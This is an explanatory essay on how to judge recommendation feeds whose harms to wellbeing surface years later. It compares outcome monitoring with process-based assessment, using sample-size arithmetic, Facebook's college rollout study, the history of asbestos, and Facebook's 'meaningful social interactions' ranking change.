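# Process-based assessment and outcome monitoring for AI-mediated harms that surface too late to measure

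## Harms that surface late, and two ways of judging a system

Some AI systems please their users but harm them, or society, years later. Recommendation feeds are the usual example, and chat assistants may turn out to be another. A *late-surfacing harm* is one that becomes measurable only after the operator can no longer easily change the system. Companies, regulators and researchers still have to judge such systems. They can wait for data on what happens to people, examine how the system works and how carefully its makers thought about it, or do some of both.

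Suppose a video app starts ranking the videos in its feed by how long it predicts each user will watch them. In surveys after the launch, users report slightly higher satisfaction. But the new ranking also lowers their wellbeing, and nobody notices as the gap between them and people on the old ranking grows by 0.02 standard deviations a year.

A standard deviation measures how far scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose users rate their lives from 0 to 10, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. A yearly loss of 0.02 standard deviations is then 0.04 of a point, less than a bad night's sleep might lower one person's rating. After five years the loss is 0.2 of a point. If everyone shifts by that amount, the share of users below 3, which is two standard deviations under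 the old average, rises from about 2.3% to 2.9%, or roughly 6,000 more people in a very bad state for every million users.

### Feeds, engagement and proxies

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks what each user sees. On a large platform, it works in stages. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes these stages for Facebook's short videos. A retrieval stage picks videos that might suit the user, models predict how the user would respond to each one, and a formula combines the predictions into a score that orders the feed.

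Most of those predictions concern *engagement*, meaning measured use such as watch time, clicks, likes and returns to the app. The invented feed is typical in this respect. According to *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), watch time has become the primary engagement signal in short-video feeds because videos start without a click and the platform logs a watch time for nearly every video it shows.

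Watch time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its operator wants. Proxies are imprecise even before anyone optimises them. Liu and colleagues point out that ten seconds of viewing means near completion for a 12-second video but an early exit from a 60-second one. Their data also could not distinguish a deliberate replay from a video that looped on an unattended phone.

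YouTube has changed proxies more than once. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube announced a move from clicks towards time watched, comparing ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show by how many people had briefly flipped to the channel. In a post explaining the change, YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. It later reported that views dropped by 20% as soon as it introduced watch time, and conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", since people stay up late watching random videos and regret it. YouTube therefore added surveys, and counts as "valued watchtime" only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars, or that a model predicts they would.

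Meta has measured one such gap. It asked Facebook users how well the video they had just seen matched their interests, and compared the answers with its existing rules for guessing interests. Only 48.3% of the videos the rules identified as true interests were so by the users' own account. A model trained on the survey answers raised this precision to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. These are the company's own figures, but they show that a platform would expect a successful launch to produce a small rise in reported satisfaction.

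None of this measures wellbeing. The survey covers one video, minutes after it played. Even *Retentive Relevance*, in which Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tried to capture long-term value, measured whether users intended to return to the platform. Someone who likes the videos, returns every night and sleeps worse as a result would count as a success on all of these measures.

Feedback loops make these harms harder to measure. In one kind of loop, the feed shows a video, the user reacts, and the reaction becomes training data for the next version of the feed. Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes such a loop in a feature built on videos that a user's friends have interacted with. The feature's ranking objective aims to maximise video engagement. In the other kind, the feed changes the user's tastes, habits or attention, and so changes how the user reacts to it.

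Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give a toy model of the second kind. A user's attention span halves with each recommended video, and the quality of the video then tops it up:

new attention = 0.5 × old attention + quality

watch time = quality × attention

Suppose quality has been 1 long enough for attention to settle at 2, giving a watch time of 2. If quality then falls to 0.5, watch time drops to 1 on the next video, then to 0.75 and about 0.63, before settling at 0.5. A test that stopped after the first video would measure only two-thirds of the eventual loss. Real tests run much longer and real users are more complicated, but when a system changes its users, the first measurement can differ a good deal from the long-run value.

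### Judging by outcome, judging by process

*Outcome monitoring* means judging a system by its measured effects on people or society. For the invented feed, this would mean repeatedly measuring wellbeing among people who get the new ranking and among comparable people who do not. Effects can also appear at a level above the single user. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) sorted 144 articles by whether they measured effects on individuals, on items such as posts or products, on the AI model itself, or on the whole system of users and platform. They treat polarisation, for instance, as a property of the whole system. Their list of nine outcomes has no separate entry for wellbeing, possibly because researchers have found other outcomes easier to measure.

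*Process-based assessment* means judging a system by its mechanism, incentives and design rationale, or by how carefully its operator examined them. The *mechanism* is the chain of causes by which a design would produce an effect. In the invented feed, a formula that rewards minutes at any hour might lead to longer sessions at night, and then to lost sleep. The *incentives* are what the operator gains. When YouTube explained its switch to watch time, it noted that more viewing also gave its partners more chances to earn revenue. The *design rationale* is the recorded reasons for building, launching or keeping a feature.

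Dean and colleagues make a related distinction between monitoring how users and systems affect each other and anticipating those effects with a model. Monitoring requires observable quantities, while anticipating requires a simple account of the causes. Most of the mathematical work on recommenders that they reviewed was about anticipating and controlling harms, with much less on checking the models against what happens.

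### Two meanings of "process"

The definition of process-based assessment covers two questions that people often confuse. One is whether the system's mechanism is harmful, and the other is whether its operator examined the risk carefully. For example, a company answers the charge that its feed is harmful by pointing to a long risk assessment, or a critic treats the lack of an assessment as proof of harm.

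Suppose the company behind the invented feed did everything a reasonable reviewer could ask. Its staff read the research, consulted sleep specialists, ran an eight-week trial with a wellbeing survey, and wrote down why they judged the risk to be low. At eight weeks the harm is about 0.003 standard deviations, which is too small for the trial to detect. The company passes on care, but its feed fails on mechanism. Now suppose a small rival shows videos from the channels a user follows, newest first, because that was the cheapest thing to build. Its staff never considered wellbeing, but its feed happens to do no harm, so the rival fails on care and passes on mechanism.

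The two verdicts also call for different remedies. The careful company should change its feed once someone finds the fault, though it is hard to see what a fine would teach it. The careless company has no fault to fix today, but its users have no reason to trust its next update.

### Where the ideas come from

The vocabulary of process and outcome owes much to medicine, particularly to Avedis Donabedian's 1966 paper *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, reprinted in the *Milbank Quarterly* (Donabedian, 2005). Donabedian distinguished the structure of care (facilities, staff, organisation) from its process (whether the doctor took a full history, justified the diagnosis and operated competently) and its outcome (recovery, restored function, survival). In *Donabedian's Lasting Framework for Health Care Quality*, Ayanian and Markel (2016) found that the scheme still informed efforts to improve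 care.

Donabedian wrote that the relevant results of medical care sometimes take decades to appear, so they are not available when the assessor needs them. Many things besides care also affect whether a patient recovers, and a poor result does not show where the fault lay. He still called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of care and thought judgements of process "less stable and less final". He also considered the division between means and ends a simplification, because care involves a chain of intermediate results, each a means to the next. The early indicators that people measure to predict a late outcome come from such a chain.

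Two of his points bear on the double meaning of "process". He observed that if an assessor wants to judge a physician's reasoning, the physician may perform well even when working from wrong data. The careful company with the harmful feed is in the same position. He also asked whether assessors who work from clinical records are rating the care or the record, and the same question applies to anyone who judges a platform's care from its documents. In one study of hospital stays in Michigan, interviews with the attending physicians added enough information to change the classification in 12.6% of cases.

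Donabedian's process assessment carries over to feeds only in part. His assessor asks whether the doctor applied what is already known to be good care, and for many treatments that knowledge rests on earlier studies of outcomes. Feed designers have no comparable body of established practice for protecting wellbeing over years, so anyone who judges a feed by its process has to supply more of the argument that the process affects wellbeing.

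A similar distinction exists in regulation. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene, and ask when each kind is likely to be effective.

| Kind of rule | What the regulator prescribes | When it suits | What it might look like for the invented feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Particular equipment or steps | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | No autoplay after midnight |
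| Performance-based | A result to reach or avoid | The regulator can measure the result cheaply | No fall in users' wellbeing beyond a set limit |
| Management-based | Planning: find the hazards, control them, keep checking | Firms differ or change fast, and results are hard to measure | A written assessment of risks to wellbeing, with a plan to reduce them |

The examples in the last column are invented. Video platforms fit fairly clearly in the last row because their systems differ, change often and have effects that are hard to measure. The EU's Digital Services Act broadly follows this approach by requiring the largest platforms to assess their own risks. Coglianese and Lazer note that some writers call such rules "process-based", using the term in its second sense, the operator's care.

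Their cases show that a good plan does not guarantee a good result. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to draw up plans for using less of them and to have an authorised planner certify each plan, but does not require firms to carry the plans out. American rules on meat and poultry go further. A processor must identify each point in production at which it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, set a limit there, monitor it and correct any breach. Inspectors can find a firm in violation for having an inadequate plan or for shipping contaminated food, which can happen even when the plan is exemplary.

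Coglianese and Lazer also mention, in a footnote, a case where regulators understand a mechanism well enough to calculate its result instead of measuring it. A regulator who knows what a plant burns can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions without a detector on the chimney. Nobody can currently convert minutes of late-night video into lost wellbeing with anything like that accuracy. If someone could, most of the disagreement over feeds would go away.

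### What each side claims

People who favour process-based assessment argue that a verdict reached after the damage does little for those harmed, whereas an examiner can study a system's mechanism, incentives and design rationale on the day it launches. An article in *Science* by Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias supports their point about delay. According to *Harmful effects of digital tech*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, the article describes research on digital harms as too slow to let governments hold companies to account. Orben told the University of Cambridge that existing scientific methods "simply cannot deal with the pace of digital technology development".

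People who favour outcome monitoring argue that a plausible story about harm is not evidence of harm, and that a rule based on a wrong story can deprive users of something they value while the real problem continues. The evidence on social media does not yet settle which stories are right. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to give small, conflicting or null results. UDLAP's *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology*, drawing on a chapter by Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski in the *World Happiness Report 2026*, warns that without better data, policy may rest on incomplete or misleading information.

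## Working out whether outcome data can arrive in time

Before launch, anyone who plans to rely on outcome data can add up five periods to get a rough idea of whether it will arrive in time:

- the time for the harm to appear
- the time to detect it
- the time to attribute it to the system and rule out other causes
- the time for the operator or a regulator to act
- the time for that action to reverse the harm

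The total has to be shorter than the time until the system becomes entrenched, meaning that so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. It also has to be shorter than the time until the operator replaces the system, because a later verdict would apply to a system no longer in use.

### How many people a study needs

Most of these periods are guesses, but a simple formula links the time to detect a harm to the number of people in the study. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, recommended that researchers memorise it for trials that compare the averages of two groups. With the harm measured in standard deviations, it is:

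n = 16 / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the true difference between the groups. The formula sets n so that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (a 5% significance level).

The 16 in Lehr's rule comes from the random error in comparing two averages. This error has a standard deviation (the "standard error") of √(2/n). A result counts as significant if it is at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to reach significance, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in all. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7/d², which the rule rounds up to 16/d².

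In the invented video feed, the gap in wellbeing grows by 0.02 standard deviations a year:

| Time since launch | Gap (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0.003 | about 1.8 million |
| 1 year | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 2 years | 0.04 | 10,000 |
| 5 years | 0.10 | 1,600 |

These are small effects by the usual standards of psychology. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes* lists 0.2 as "small", and the feed would take ten years to cause harm of that size.

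A longer study needs fewer people because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap it has to detect. If the gap grows in proportion to time, a five-year study needs one twenty-fifth as many people as a one-year study, but users bear the harm for four more years and any remedy starts four years later.

The answer also depends heavily on the guess at d. *Sample size calculations* describes Lehr's rule as a close approximation to the exact formula, but in its blood-pressure example, plausible inputs gave sample sizes from 75 to 4,624 people per group. If the feed's harm grew by 0.01 a year instead of 0.02, every number in the last column would quadruple.

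### The sum for the invented feed

A large platform could survey 40,000 users per group without much trouble, while a university team might struggle to follow 1,600. Here is the sum for each, with invented but fairly ordinary durations:

| Period | The company | An outside team |
|---|---|---|
| Harm grows large enough to detect | 1 year | 5 years |
| Survey and analysis | 3 months | 6 months |
| Attribution | 3 months | 18 months |
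| Action | 3 months | 1 year |
| Reversal | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total | 2 years | 8.5 years |

The company can attribute the harm quickly if it runs a holdout, a random group of users kept on the old ranking. The outside team has to find comparable people and argue about whether they are comparable. Its recommendation then goes to a regulator, whose investigation can be slow.

If the company rebuilds its ranking every three years, its own study finishes a year before the next rebuild, while the outside study finishes more than five years after it. The harm is the same in both cases, so whether outcome monitoring is feasible depends heavily on who measures the harm.

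### Dropout and the missing control group

Both totals assume that everyone stays in the study. If a fifth leave each year, about a third remain after five years. The outside team would then have to recruit roughly 4,900 people per group to finish with 1,600, which is expensive but manageable.

Dropout is a bigger problem when the harm itself makes people leave. Suppose the users who sleep worst delete the app and stop answering surveys. The remaining users look healthier than the full group would, so a true gap of 0.10 might show up as 0.06. Detecting a gap of 0.06 takes about 4,400 people per group, and a study of that size would still underestimate the harm.

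The comparison group can also disappear as the feature spreads. If a share c of that group starts using the new ranking and suffers the full harm, the measured gap shrinks to d × (1 − c). With half the comparison group exposed, the five-year study needs 6,400 people per group. With 90% exposed it needs 160,000, and with everyone exposed no sample is large enough.

People who never open the app may still feel its effects through those who do. Pappalardo and colleagues note that users in a control group respond to the choices of users who receive the recommendations, so an experiment cannot fully isolate the control group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an American election in which Facebook showed users a message about friends who had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. Comparing individual users without counting the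 effect on their friends would have missed about four-fifths of the extra votes.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to find non-users who represent the general population. Researchers therefore often ask users to give up a platform for a few weeks, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to testing the language app Duolingo by asking long-time learners to stop for a week. The learners would keep nearly all their fluency, so the app would appear to have taught them almost nothing. A short break from a feed could likewise miss years of accumulated harm.

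### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's early growth briefly provided the unexposed group that is now hard to find. The site launched at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and opened to the public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the site's arrival dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of student health that had more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008.

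The study used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook and subtracts the change over the same period at colleges whose access to Facebook had not changed. The remainder is the estimated effect, provided the two sets of colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Facebook's arrival at a college raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues estimated was about 22% of the effect of losing a job. They calculated that this was equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The effect seemed to grow with exposure, but their most robust methods could track it for only two survey periods after the rollout, because after that no colleges without Facebook remained for comparison.

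Lehr's rule suggests that about 2,200 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.085, and the main analysis had almost 360,000 responses. But students at the same college resemble each other, and the comparison used only four groups of colleges. The resulting standard error was 0.033, about what a simple randomised trial with 1,800 people per group would give. A study that precise has 80% power only for effects of 0.09 or more. The invented feed would take over four and a half years to produce an effect that large.

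The paper appeared in November 2022, more than 18 years after the Harvard launch and 16 after the public opening. If the estimate is right, the harm appeared within a few semesters. The last survey responses dated from 2008, so most of the delay came after the outcome data existed.

Attribution is still in dispute. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, pointed out that the result loses statistical significance if either the first or the last group of colleges is left out. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040. The result therefore depends on comparing places like Harvard and Duke with a range of community colleges. Students at these two sets of colleges already differed in mental health by about as much as the estimated effect.

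Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping the first group could bias the estimate downwards, because its students were at higher risk and had used Facebook longest. Eckles, who had previously worked for Facebook, agreed that this could affect the size of the average effect, but he was questioning whether the comparison identified a causal effect at all. He also agreed that 0.059 and 0.085 are statistically compatible. The study is still some of the better evidence on the question, but it would not have given a settled answer to a regulator who had waited for it.

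### Measuring care instead of deaths

Hospitals have a similar problem with rare outcomes, and in some cases they can avoid the wait by measuring process. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, compared two imaginary hospitals that treat heart attacks. Trials had already shown that certain drugs, including aspirin, save lives. Mant and Hicks assumed that 30% of patients die if a hospital uses none of these drugs and 14% die if it uses them fully.

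Suppose one hospital uses none of the drugs and the other achieves 31% of full use, which lowers its death rate to 25%. An assessor needs about 1,350 patients at each hospital, or three years of admissions, to detect the difference from deaths, but only 27 at each by checking which patients received the drugs. Detecting a smaller difference, 30% against 29% mortality, would take 73 years by counting deaths and four months by checking drug use.

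Lehr's rule shows why. Its original form is 16s²/d², where s is the standard deviation and d is the gap to be detected. For a yes-or-no outcome, s² is p(1 − p), with p the average rate. For deaths, p is 27.5% and the gap is 5 percentage points, which gives about 1,280 patients. For treatment, the gap is 31 points, which gives about 22. Poor care shows up in nearly every record of a missed drug but causes relatively few extra deaths.

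Counting prescriptions instead of deaths depends on earlier trials that linked the drugs to survival, and Mant and Hicks call process monitoring inappropriate without such evidence. They also left out factors such as the skill of the cardiac arrest team, which might affect deaths without appearing in a count of prescriptions. A platform could count late-night autoplay sessions just as quickly, but it has no trials linking those sessions to harm.

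### Collingridge's dilemma and the history of asbestos

The other side of the comparison is how long a system stays easy to change. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People can control a technology early on, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow.

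Asbestos is one of the longest documented examples. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* begins with it, and Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, the report's chapter on the subject, give these dates:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports lung injuries and describes sharp, jagged dust particles |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work |
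| 1930 | A British government study finds asbestosis, a lung disease, in 66% of workers employed for 20 years or more |
| 1931 | Britain regulates dust in parts of asbestos manufacturing |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the expected risk of lung cancer in workers exposed for 20 years or more |
| 1960 | Researchers publish evidence from South Africa linking asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer |
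| 1969 | Britain tightens its rules on dust, but ignores cancer |
| 1998–99 | Britain and then the EU ban asbestos |

Historians disagree about when the evidence against asbestos became strong enough to act on. *Too little too late* argues that there was no compelling medical or scientific evidence until the late 1920s, and that the early warnings look decisive only in hindsight. This is a fair objection to counting a full century of neglect. But even counting from 1930, Britain took 68 years to ban asbestos, and Gee and Greenberg found only two prosecutions under the 1931 rules between 1931 and 1968. They cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, rather than 1993, would have meant about 34,000 fewer victims in the Netherlands.

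Some of the delay is biological. Lung cancer took 20 to 25 years to appear after exposure, and mesothelioma about 40. Factories reduced their dust levels during those years, so when bad results arrived, manufacturers could answer that conditions had improved, and nobody could prove them wrong for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

Dropout also hid part of the harm. The 1930 study examined only current workers, so it missed anyone who had left because of ill health. In the 1980s, workers at British plants still pointed to healthy retired colleagues at the annual pensioners' party as evidence that asbestos was safe.

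### When outcome data does arrive in time

Outcome data does not always come too late, and the same history includes a fairly quick attribution. In the South African study, researchers traced 47 cases of mesothelioma and found earlier asbestos exposure in all but two. Most experts accepted the causal link by 1964, four years after publication. The disease is normally so rare that a few dozen cases were persuasive, though the victims' exposure had happened decades earlier. Low wellbeing has many common causes, so a few dozen unhappy users of a feed would be very weak evidence that the feed had harmed them.

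Some effects also appear quickly. Facebook's voting message changed behaviour by election day. An inquest can investigate a single death without a control group. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with a London coroner's inquest that attributed the 2017 suicide of 14-year-old Molly Russell to "depression and the negative effects of online content". Such a finding cannot establish how common the harm is, but it can justify looking for more cases.

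Outcome data can be useful as a warning before there is enough of it to prove a problem. *Use of cumulative mortality data in patients with acute myocardial infarction* compared actual with expected heart-attack deaths at 20 hospitals over three months. The 2,153 patients averaged about 108 per hospital, far fewer than Mant and Hicks would require for a firm comparison of two hospitals. A running count of deaths can still show an assessor which hospital to examine first.

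Natural experiments can shorten the wait because the data may already exist. Outages, staggered launches and school phone bans create groups that differ in exposure, and researchers can sometimes compare them using old surveys. But companies and schools do not choose dates at random. Facebook's rollout began at elite colleges, and Eckles's main objection stems from this.

Early adopters' outcomes indicate what may happen to everyone else. In the 1930 asbestos study, 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the industry had disease, while none of those with less than four years did. Newer workers could in principle have learned their own prospects from the older ones. A company that launches a feed in one country two years before the rest can learn from its first users in the same way, as long as they are reasonably like the later ones.

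The most practical counterexample is a design that the operator can reverse. Genus and Stirling argue that later writers have neglected much of Collingridge's advice, which included keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment. If the company behind the invented feed keeps the old ranking working, it might switch back in a day, but its users' wellbeing could take much longer to recover. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that changes in mental health built up over years may not reverse on the same schedule, if they reverse at all. Counting only the day needed to restore the old software would therefore underestimate the last period in the sum.

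Orben and Matias propose shortening the total time by letting the periods overlap. According to the University of Cambridge, they want public registries of harms, and tests of remedies that begin while researchers are still gathering evidence of those harms. A test could start on less evidence if a company obstructed independent research. Testing early seems most attractive for changes that are easy to make and undo, where a false alarm would do users little harm.

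### When the system has already changed

Even a study that finishes before the system becomes entrenched may describe a version that no longer exists. Matias told the University of Cambridge that technology products change daily or weekly, and that research can be out of date before researchers finish it. Braghieri and colleagues studied a version of Facebook that had profiles and friend connections but no content feed. They state that their estimates do not apply directly to features that came later.

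Which findings apply to a new version depends on why the old one did harm. Braghieri and colleagues found larger effects among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those living off campus, and changes in what students believed about other people's drinking. They read this as evidence that Facebook did harm partly by encouraging social comparison. If that is right, the result is relevant to any later product that shows users a flattering selection of other people's lives, though the size of the effect could be quite different. A regulator could learn much less from the estimate of 0.085 alone, because it describes a website from 2005.

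The same applies to the invented feed. If, after eight and a half years, the outside team reports only that "version 3" lowered wellbeing, the company can reply that it now runs version 9. But if the team also shows that the harm came from rewarding minutes watched late at night, anyone can check whether version 9 still does that.

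## Tracing the path from design and incentives to harm

An assessor can look for a mechanism like this before anyone has outcome data, by working from the design towards the harm one link at a time. Most of the work fits into six steps, shown here for the invented feed:

1. Write down what the system optimises and from which signals. The feed ranks videos by predicted minutes watched, and learns to predict them from watch time logged at every hour of the day.
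2. Find where the proxy and the user's interest part. A minute at 1 a.m. counts for as much as a minute at 6 p.m., but it costs the user sleep.
3. Follow the feedback loop. Tired users may find it harder to stop. Their long sessions become training data, and the next version gets better at finding videos that keep tired people watching.
4. Ask who gains if the harm continues. The company shows more advertisements. Users who sleep badly may never connect this with the app, so they have little reason to leave.
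5. Read the design rationale and the launch decisions. Did staff expect longer nights? If anyone objected, why did the company go ahead?
6. State what observation would break the path. Suppose the company stops rewarding minutes after midnight for a random group of users. If they go to bed no earlier than everyone else, the reward for late minutes is probably not what keeps people up.

Without the last step, a path can become an explanation that fits any result. The test is often quick, because the effect at one link can be much larger than the early effect on wellbeing. If the ranking delays bedtime by 0.2 standard deviations, an assessor would need about 400 people per group to detect the delay by Lehr's rule, compared with 1.8 million to detect the loss of wellbeing at eight weeks. Finding the delay would support only that link. The assessor would still need evidence that later bedtimes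 lower wellbeing, because people who reason from mechanisms have often been wrong about links that seemed obvious.

Outsiders can begin the first four steps using what companies publish about their ranking. The European Commission has also drawn inferences from watch time in its cases against platforms. The fifth step usually requires documents that the company does not publish.

### When more viewing leaves users worse off

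The second step is the hardest to do from usage data alone. Suppose an app can fill its feed with one of two kinds of content. Each item of content A is worth +1 to the user, who continues to another item with probability 0.8. Each item of content B is worth −0.2, and the user continues with probability 0.95. The average session is 1 / (1 − probability of continuing) items long:

| | Value per item | Probability of continuing | Average items viewed | Total value |
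|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content A | +1 | 0.8 | 5 | +5 |
| Content B | −0.2 | 0.95 | 20 | −4 |

A system that maximises items viewed picks B.

Either a greedy company or a well-meaning one might make that choice. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

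The model splits each user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the current item. "System 2" looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more
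- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next without considering whether to leave

Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The wanted part of a session averages 1/(1 − q) items, each with a net value of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 may keep going for a while. This unwanted part averages p/(1 − p) items, and each costs the user W, because the user gives up something else and gets nothing back. Adding the two parts gives:

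items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user always wants five items on average. Here is what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

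The platform sees engagement rise steadily until p reaches about 0.91, where the average session has 15 items and the user gains nothing. Any further increase in p makes the user quit abruptly. Until then, the platform cannot tell from session length alone how much the user benefits. An average of nine items can mean a net value of 6, as in the table, or 18 if p is zero and the user wants nine items.

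Moreishness can sometimes be good for users, because the same features can make content both harder to put down and more enjoyable. If the value of an item in this example rises by 0.8 × p, the user does best at p = 0.5, with a net value of 11 instead of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement can be misleading for reasons other than moreishness. A platform can hold users for longer with content that takes more time to satisfy them but is worth less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough.

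Content B could not win in their model. Its users can predict the average value of a visit, so anyone facing a total of −4 would never open the app. A platform can eliminate all the benefit to these users, but it cannot leave them worse off than if they had stayed away. B wins only with users who do not foresee the loss. That seems a reasonable assumption for late-surfacing harms, which are hard for anyone to predict. Because these users do not quit, the platform does not get the one warning it otherwise would.

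A platform could use the model to test a proposed path from design to harm. For example, it could survey users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction keeps rising with length, compulsive use becomes a less likely explanation, but if it rises and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform could also ask users how much time they had wanted to spend. In the row with p = 0.8, users wanted five items and viewed nine. Minimising the gap between wanted and actual use would be a poor target, because the gap is also zero when nobody visits.

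These surveys would detect what users regret, which may not include the late harm. The model also leaves out the third step, because its content does not adapt and past viewing does not change the user. Dean and colleagues' toy model of attention includes some of what this model omits.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook tried to replace a misleading proxy, but the new one was misleading too. Adam Mosseri, then head of its News Feed, announced that the feed would prioritize posts that sparked conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research showing that passive viewing was worse for wellbeing than interacting with others. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

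*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents that add a second reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, users were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. The two reasons are compatible. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

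Facebook scored posts by the responses they drew, and called the total "meaningful social interactions", or MSI:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

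Comments are the weak point, because a quarrel can produce as many as a friendly conversation and the reported weights don't distinguish the two. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in autumn 2018. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Even if only a tenth of those comments counted as significant, that tenth would have earned the post as many points as 48,000 likes, before multipliers.

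The feedback loop ran through publishers and political parties, who saw what spread and made more of it. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. An assessor who modelled only the users would have missed this part of the path.

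According to an internal note reported by CNN Business, Facebook built the first version of the change in just over a month, and people had asked how rigorous research could set the weight of a like against a comment in that time. A spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of internal and external research had led to the change, and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch.

By August 2018 Facebook's tests showed that time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted. The decline in comments had slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users thought the quality of their feeds had dropped. Hagey and Horwitz give this account of what followed:

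| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | A data scientist proposes limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither follow nor are friends with the original poster |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduces the weight on predicted resharing down the chain, for civic and health content |
| April 2020 | Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, presents Zuckerberg with a plan to extend this to other content |
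| August 2021 | Facebook announces wider tests of putting less weight on likely comments and shares for political content |

Stepanov wrote after her meeting that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Her memo is useful for the fourth step because it identifies the measure the company would not give up. Facebook had accepted a fall in time spent, so it was not simply maximising minutes.

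The evidence is fairly good that Facebook's ranking formula rewarded hostile and false content. Publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive, and early tests, which could have found no effect, found that reducing the weight on later reshares reduced the spread of false content. The evidence that the change to the formula made whole societies angrier is much weaker. Parties had a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices, and BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic. One security firm counted a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the 15 months it studied began in autumn 2017, before the change and amid clashes over Catalan independence. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, which is a reasonable response to the claim about societies but does not address the incentive.

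Facebook had warning signs within about half a year, sooner than in the example of the invented feed, but it took more than two years to make a partial fix and more than three and a half to announce wider tests. Better outcome data might have shortened the delay, but the company was slow to act on the data it had.

### What internal documents can and cannot settle

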